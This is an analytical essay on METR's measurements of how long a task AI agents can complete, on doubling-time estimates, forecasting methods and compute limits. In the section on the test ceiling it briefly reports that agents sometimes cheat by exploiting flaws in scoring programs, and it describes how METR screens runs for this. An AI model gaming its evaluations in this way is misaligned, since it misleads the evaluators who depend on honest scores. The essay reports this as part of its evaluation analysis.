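But the errors don't always cancel. When METR added and replaced tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The trend line became steeper although the models had not changed. Another revision could make it flatter, which would look like a bend.

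The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should, because skilled people finish sooner, and growth in the horizon would seem to slow as models reached those tasks.

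The scale may also be uneven for shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that for tasks of two to 30 minutes, human time is a weak guide to how difficult a task is for AI. If difficulty hardly rises over that range, a small gain in ability is enough to move a model's horizon from one end to the other. Leading models crossed the range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The uneven scale could therefore account for some of the growth in those years, and for a slowdown afterward.

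A bend is also hard to recognize when a test runs out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its enlarged task collection as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to these horizons anyway, using 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

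Ge and colleagues compared the curves by averaging the squared difference between each model's measured and fitted horizon. This error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Measuring the errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at two minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60, but that adds only about 4 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that is 10% off for a model with a 160-minute horizon adds 256. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would be more than 40 times as large as the other one. METR fitted its exponential on that scale, so it was minimizing a different error from the one used in the comparison. The S-curve was fitted to minimize the error used in the comparison, and it has three adjustable parameters,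 while the exponential has two.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, point out that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to, and accept that exponential growth may continue. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and the wide range of ceilings that fit early data supports that claim.

Their particular S-curve did badly, though. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the paper. Even the lower end of the interval Cotra gives for that model, 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), is well above that ceiling. METR had already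 put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December, but it was not among the 15 models, and its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to rule out the S-curve.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which splits progress into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers a model's general training. The reasoning term covers training to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. It is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the inflection point at November 21, 2024 for base models and at June 6, 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper. If the fit is right, the horizon kept growing because reasoning became the main source of growth as base models leveled off.

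When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If each grows 10% a month, the product grows 21%, and once one levels off, the product grows only 10%. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. With only two curves, the plateau is an assumption of the model, not a finding from the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau".

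They also tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially. Its error was 2,875, compared with 204 for the S-curves, and they take this as evidence for S-curves. But METR's simple exponential, which is the special case of that version where reasoning adds nothing, had an error of only 340. The larger error must therefore come from fitting the model to success on individual tasks rather than to the horizons themselves.

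The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the two-part model began to level off. AI models soon exceeded both forecasts. Kwa and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029, and working back from that gives about three hours for February 2026, a quarter of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, according to Faisal, the best models had reached a horizon of about a work week and the trend had not broken.

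Someone could still refit the model with a later inflection point for reasoning, or add a third part, so the general idea is hard to refute. The real disagreement is about how often to expect breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main ones behind today's language models as multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between them shrink from 43 years to two, though the list may exaggerate the acceleration because recent steps are easier to remember than old ones. Still, three of the five fall within the last decade, and two of those fall within the years METR's data cover. METR's exponential trend therefore already includes the effect of new methods, and it will continue only if they keep coming or the existing ones have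 further to go.

### Slower growth without a ceiling

Even a clear bend does not show where a curve is heading. Epidemics are the textbook example of an S-curve, and scientists understand why epidemics end far better than they understand AI progress. Yet in *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) answer "No, they can't" to their own question of whether anyone can forecast the turning point of a growing epidemic.

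Their model adds a lockdown to the usual equations. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If the lockdown eventually leaves a quarter of people in circulation, that number falls to 0.75 and the epidemic shrinks. If it leaves half in circulation, the number falls to 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, with a doubling time four times as long. The curve of infections bends downward in both cases, so you can't tell from the bend which of the two is happening.

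Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to March 29, 2020, two and a half weeks into the closures. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that infections would peak under the existing measures. Spain tightened its lockdown on March 30, and infections peaked around April 18, so the peak does not prove the forecast wrong. But the uncertainty remained even when the researchers used error-free data generated from the model itself, and adding more data did not always reduce it.

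Growth in hard disk density slowed after 2012 but remained exponential, with a doubling time of 8.5 years. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve at the first sign of slowing would have predicted the slowdown correctly but wrongly expected density to level off.

### Ends predicted too early and too late

Experts have often announced the end of a trend that then continued. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, collected several cases, including the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. Another is the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which projected year after year that solar installations would level off or even dip, but they kept growing. If installations grow 30% a year, a forecast that they will stay flat is 23% too low after one year and 73% too low after five. The agency bases its main scenarios on policies that governments have adopted or announced, so they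 are not quite forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

The United Nations has made the same mistake with falling birth rates. In country after country, it projected that the rate would level off, but the rate kept falling. Alexander notes that South Korea's may finally have flattened in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

Moore's law has also outlived many such predictions, including the ones for 2010 and 2020. But a long list of failed predictions doesn't show that a trend will continue. If a skeptic predicts every January that a 50-year trend will end that year, 49 of the predictions fail even though the trend does end. Someone who always predicts another year of growth is wrong only once, but the error may be large. Kryder and Kim's forecast of disk capacity in 2020, for example, was about 20 times too high.

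A trend can also speed up just before it bends, so recent acceleration is little evidence against a slowdown. Processor speeds were rising faster than before in 2002, two years before they leveled off, and disk density grew fastest in the 15 years before it slowed.

A trend can also continue and exceed the predictions of even those forecasters who expect no slowdown. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the seven-month doubling trend. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

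### Lindy's rule

If the data can't show when a trend will end, its age might at least give a rough guess. Lindy's rule gives the chance that something which has lasted T years will last at least t more:

chance of lasting = T/(T + t)

The usual argument for it assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if the T years so far are no more than T/(T + t) of its total life, and the probability of this is also T/(T + t).

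Alexander applies the rule to AI, which he treats as having improved on its current path since 2019. After seven years, the trend has a 78% chance (7/9) of lasting at least two more years and a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven. He offers this as a default for people who distrust detailed forecasts, and asks anyone who expects an earlier end to explain why.

Alexander's 22% depends on which version of Lindy's law he uses. People often state the law as an average, with a process's expected remaining life equal to its current age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple of current age, lifetimes follow a power law. When that multiple is one, a process that has lasted T years has a (T/(T + t))² chance of lasting another t years. A trend that has lasted seven years would then have a 40% chance of ending within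 the next two, almost twice Alexander's figure. In his version, seven more years is the median, and the average is infinite because of a small chance of enormously long lives.

Lifetimes need not follow a power law. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts it with memoryless extinction, in which an old species is as likely to die out in the next year as a young one. If trends had a constant 5% chance of ending each year, about 10% would end in any two years, whatever their age. Human lives follow a third pattern, in which the risk of death rises with age. Lindy's rule fails for them, since it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. *Supercentenarian paradox* (2022) shows that if survival falls faster than exponentially, the chance of living a fixed number of further years approaches zero at great ages. A trend that is using up a fixed amount of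 room, such as the shrinking of magnetic grains, also becomes more likely to end as it gets older.

Researchers could find out which pattern technology trends follow by plotting how many survive to each age. A straight line with only the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale would mean that a trend's chance of ending doesn't depend on its age. A straight line with both the number and the age on logarithmic scales would support Lindy's rule. The data would need to include trends that ended early, which existing collections tend to omit.

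### Whose age, and which trend?

The rule is also sensitive to the start date. As of 2026, plausible choices for AI give these results:

| Starting point | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| GPT-2 and the start of METR's data, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

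Alexander describes the relevant age as the time since the trend last changed shape. If growth in the time horizon sped up in 2024, the last row fits his definition best. The 50% is then the chance that the trend changes in any way, including by speeding up again.

Measuring the trend's age in doublings instead of years also raises the estimated risk that it will end soon. The horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. At four months per doubling, the next two years would add six more, and the chance that the trend ends before then would be 6/20, or 30%. Measuring in years would give the same estimate only if the pace had never changed.

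Performance on real work may be a separate trend with a much shorter record. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80% horizon on actual research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Lindy's rule gives a trend with a four-month record an 86% chance of ending within two years. The figure is high because OpenAI only recently began to publish the data, so it is very weak evidence about AI.

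The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started to ask how long growth in the time horizon would last because METR had published a striking chart of it. Trends attract attention when they are moving fast, which for a fad is often near its peak.

Alexander recommends the rule only for someone who knows nothing about the process, and forecasters usually know something. In 2002, the trends in clock speed and transistor count were equally old, so the rule would have given each a 6% chance of ending within two years. Only the clock speed trend ended, and what engineers already knew about leakage was a reason to worry about that trend but not the other.

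*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the recent speed-up in the growth of AI agents' time horizons to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing budget, so the essay expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training used a sizable share. Faisal's report of a 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

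## Has the seven-month trend in AI agents held so far?

Since about 2024, AI agents have improved faster than the seven-month trend. The length of task that the best agents can complete on METR's tests has doubled every three to four months. The speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Agents are also improving at research work inside AI companies, but they seem to be much less reliable there and to improve more slowly.

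### From two seconds to a working week

The table follows the 50% time horizon from GPT-2 to the latest models. A dash means that the estimate comes without an interval.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | — |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | — |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | — |
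| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | — |

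For models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the values with intervals come from METR's January 2026 revision. The values for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from Lee. The last two rows are the least certain. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than that. Faisal attributes the GPT-6 Astra figure to The Information.

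If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 72,000-fold since GPT-2. That is 16 doublings in seven and a half years, or one every 5.6 months on average. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have grown from the original estimate of 110 minutes for o3 to about ten hours by September 2026. The reported horizon is four times as long, which puts agents two doublings, or 14 months, ahead of the trend.

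The series is also incomplete because METR can't test every release. METR asks readers not to treat its chart as a full record of the most capable models. In mid-2026, for example, it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### How fast is the horizon doubling?

The answer depends on the years and on the set of tasks:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
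| 2019 to April 2025 | Original paper | 207 days | 166–240 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Revised, January 2026 | 196 days | — |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | — |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | — |

The doubling time since 2019 looks unaffected by the new tasks partly because METR could not rerun the oldest models, so it combined its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as they would if growth had sped up.

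METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that were more open-ended. The Information put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

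Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of nearly seven months, so a doubling time of 3.6 months means the pace has almost doubled since their paper. Faisal and Newsroom America both mistakenly say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would mean almost no change. The pace has probably not kept increasing since January. If the 110-day doubling time covers the period since 2024, growth was somewhat slower than METR estimated in January, when it put the doubling time at 89 days.

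The horizons are consistent with the new figure. They rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, which is 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check, because METR measured GPT-5 on the older tasks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks?

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which made the trend line steeper. Comparing GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this matters:

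| Estimates used | Doubling time, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Doubling time, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 6.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Revised tasks | 7.3 months | 5.0 months |

Growth is faster in the second period with either set of tasks, but the change is much smaller with the original set. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run value of 196 days on the original tasks, though not on the revised ones, so the speed-up on the original tasks alone could have been chance.

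The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Choosing a starting year after seeing a few fast results tends to exaggerate a change in the trend. Results from later models have confirmed faster growth, but not a sudden change in January 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then, which suggests that the pace increased gradually.

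### How much can a few tasks change?

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its horizon calculations. Its software had penalized steep curves, so each model's success rate appeared to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For strong models, this put the 50% point at too long a task length. Removing the penalty reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's analysis later that month, but had less effect on earlier models. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace.

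Other choices affect the horizon estimate more. If METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a higher success rate, but its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to nine. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon also depends heavily on a few machine-learning problems. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but five of the longest, from a collection called RE-Bench, are public. On one of them, a chatbot-training problem, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate. But without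 the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to just over seven hours.

METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest listed times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

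The following table applies METR's alternatives to Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the average doubling time since GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4's horizon stays at 3.5 minutes:

| Change to the calculation | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 12 hours | 4.5 months |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours | 4.8 months |
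| Use the least favorable of the reasonable curves | About 8 hours | 4.9 months |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| Reduce by 30% for errors in task length | 8.4 hours | 4.9 months |
| Reduce by 60% for errors in task length | 4.8 hours | 5.5 months |

Even with the largest correction, the horizon's doubling time has been shorter than the 7.3 months it averaged between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A three-year speed-up is therefore hard to explain away by changing one assumption, though several errors together could account for more of it.

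The same corrections can greatly change the estimated pace over a few months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months when measured on all the tasks, but about every six months if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was just over seven hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

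### The test ceiling

A test can't show where a model's ability ends unless it includes tasks the model can't solve. In early 2026, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Of its 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra. With so few clear failures, there was little to limit how high the estimate could go, so its interval extends to 66 hours.

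The test ceiling can make a model look either too strong or too weak. A lucky success on one of the few long tasks can push the estimated horizon far above its true value. If the hardest task takes 30 hours, the test also can't show that a model is able to do month-long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, suspected that the published horizons were too low. She pointed out that agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Such projects come with unusually precise specifications, so agents may do worse on other work of that length.

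Marcus (2026) suggests in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that requiring models to succeed more than half the time gets around the ceiling, because METR's tasks then leave plenty of room for improvement. At 80% success, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to the chart Naam reproduces. Both are well below the 16-hour limit, so the ceiling can't account for most of the increase, though some of it comes from METR's March correction, which raised 80% horizons.

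The November update is stronger evidence that the speed-up isn't an effect of the ceiling. It added much longer tasks, which should have brought the newest models back toward the old trend if the short doubling times had come only from a handful of tasks near the limit. The Information reports that this didn't happen. However, longer tasks are harder to time, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

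Agents can also raise their scores by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide how to score them. These decisions can change a model's horizon considerably when it depends on a few long tasks.

### Other measures of AI progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research organization behind it, estimates that the best models' score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

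Naam notes that among models METR has tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to the pace METR has measured recently. The check is only partly independent, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons, but the index covers a broader range of tests.

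METR also studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If time horizons had sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would have almost halved again in late 2025, but the reported doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show this.

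The difference has several possible explanations. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace before or after it. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation, but outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the published report.

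METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would produce the same improvement. The agent would produce more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It roughly estimates that human experts needed 16 hours, or about $2,500, to make the training 1% faster (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*).

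METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would pay for about 21 hours of human work at the same rate, the same order of magnitude as the time horizons METR measured in the spring. The newer models clearly did better, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a series that starts at zero.

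### Work that is hard to check

METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so AI agents may improve faster on them than on work whose success is unclear or takes months to confirm.

The November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI testing, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that the models fell short. These results show a serious weakness in current agents, but without comparable scores from older models, they can't show how quickly judgment is improving.

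Even in software, work that passes an automatic check may not be good enough to use. When human maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, they rejected about half for problems such as poor code quality (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026)). Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in their paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. He also criticizes METR for basing its task times on a small, biased sample of people.

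These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of any office job. They don't contradict the measured growth on well-defined software tasks, and they don't change the doubling time if messiness shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differed greatly between them. The tasks in those fields also had known answers, so the finding is better evidence of a wider trend in work that can be checked than in work that needs judgment.

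### Research at OpenAI

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

We can convert these rates into approximate time horizons by placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through both:

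| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The first row suggests that agents progressed faster than the original seven-month trend but slower than METR's recent one. The second row suggests that their reliability on short tasks hardly improved, but this is much less certain because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes.

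The 80% horizon may be so short because OpenAI combined very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required writing code for the systems that run finished models. By broader category, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure (TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). If some kinds of work remain difficult even in small pieces, the overall success rate may never reach 80%, however short the tasks are. The 80% horizon would then depend on the mix of work as well as the agents' ability.

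According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that researchers may have started to delegate different tasks as the models improved. The success rates exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned which tasks suited the agents, but understate it if they delegated harder tasks as their trust grew.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* bases its argument on tasks that agents complete with 80% success. Naam estimates that agents reach this level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. By his estimate, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold compared with AI 2027, a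 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress.

The factor of 33 compares OpenAI's data with a time horizon that Naam estimated from ECI scores, not one that METR measured. That estimate puts the 80% horizon of the latest models at about nine hours. METR's chart shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI. But that model is older, so the true gap for OpenAI's October models could be larger.

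Much of the gap may come from differences in the experience of the workers each estimate assumes. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. Naam acknowledges that the difference could be up to tenfold. If OpenAI estimated times for its own experienced researchers, its 16-minute tasks would take newcomers between 1.3 and 4.8 hours. That would reduce the gap from 33 times to about two to seven times. At 50% success, the implied horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to between 11 and 40 hours, and the upper end matches METR's working week.

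At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would make up even a constant factor of 33 in about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. The rough horizons calculated from OpenAI's rates also suggest a widening gap, even at 50% success, where the doubling time was five months instead of 3.6.

The difference between the two success rates also raises doubts about METR's assumption that 99% horizons follow a similar trend to the horizons it measures. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, since this would take many more very short tasks. It bases the assumption on its 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon seems to have grown much faster than the 80% one. If the same happens in other workplaces, agents could keep taking on longer tasks while people still have to check most of the short ones. OpenAI's series covers only seven months,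 and Google has published data for a single period, so we don't yet know how general this pattern is.

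## How long can the inputs behind the AI agent trend keep growing?

AI agents have improved because companies trained them with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, found better training methods and, more recently, used AI in their own research. The computing power used in the largest training runs probably can't keep growing this fast for many more years, because the supply of AI chips is growing much more slowly. Agents may still keep improving quickly if AI makes research more productive. The most detailed evidence that it does comes from one company, which has kept much of that evidence secret.

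### The 3.4-month trend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That is 18 doublings in just over five years.

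Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as many, or 1.5 × 10²³. If training compute had kept growing at that pace for eight more years, it would have doubled another 28 times, and the largest run of late 2025 would have used almost 5 × 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI, extending a slower trend from 2022, projected about 8 × 10²⁵ for 2025, less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

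OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. That limit was quite close, although OpenAI wrote that "absolute limits remain far away". If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 49% more of it each year, as it has for AI chips since 2023, the cost of hardware for the largest run rises almost eightfold a year and would go from $5 million to more than $1 trillion in six years.

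Estimates of the doubling time differ by period and by the models they include:

| Models included | Steady period | Doubling time | Doublings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI systems | 1959–2012 | About 2 years | About 26 | Researchers adopted graphics processors and spent more |
| OpenAI's selection of large runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 18 | Costs could not keep rising at that pace |
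| More than 100 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 24 | No break within the period |
| Leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 13 | No break so far |

The third row comes from a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and co-authors, which Epoch AI used for its projection, and the last comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The second and third rows cover some of the same years, so part of the difference between them must come from which models each analysis included. OpenAI's trend line followed exceptional projects such as AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. The original transformer, whose design today's language models use, came out the same year but took about 20,000 times less compute.

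### Money, chips and electricity

The slower trend still depends on rapidly rising budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. Most of the remaining growth comes from better chips, which contribute a factor of 1.49 a year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

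At that rate, a $1 billion training run today would be followed by a $150 billion run in four years. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as the price-performance of chips, which doubles about every 20 months. Training compute grew at roughly that pace before deep learning.

In 2022, Epoch AI projected three possible dates for a return to this slower pace, depending on how fast the cost of computation falls. If the cost fell tenfold every 12 years, the six-month doubling could last about eight more years, until 2030. It could last about 12 years if the cost fell tenfold every seven years, and about 18 if it did so every four years. Epoch AI gave the first case a weight of 75%. Chips have since improved faster than that case assumed, at a rate that cuts costs tenfold in just under six years. But training compute has also grown slightly faster than projected,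 which uses up the available money sooner.

Chip supply is a tighter constraint. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It now doubles every nine months, while training compute doubles in a little over five months. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Because chips also deliver more computing per dollar each year, 2.5-fold growth in capacity means spending on AI chips rises by about 70% a year, far more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs.

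Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Suppose a company's largest run uses 5% of its computing capacity, and this capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. If the run grows fivefold a year, its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after four years. After that, the run can hardly grow faster than the company's total capacity. The leading developers could also rent chips that others use now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. But doubling their share of the world's chips would sustain the growth in training compute for only about a year.

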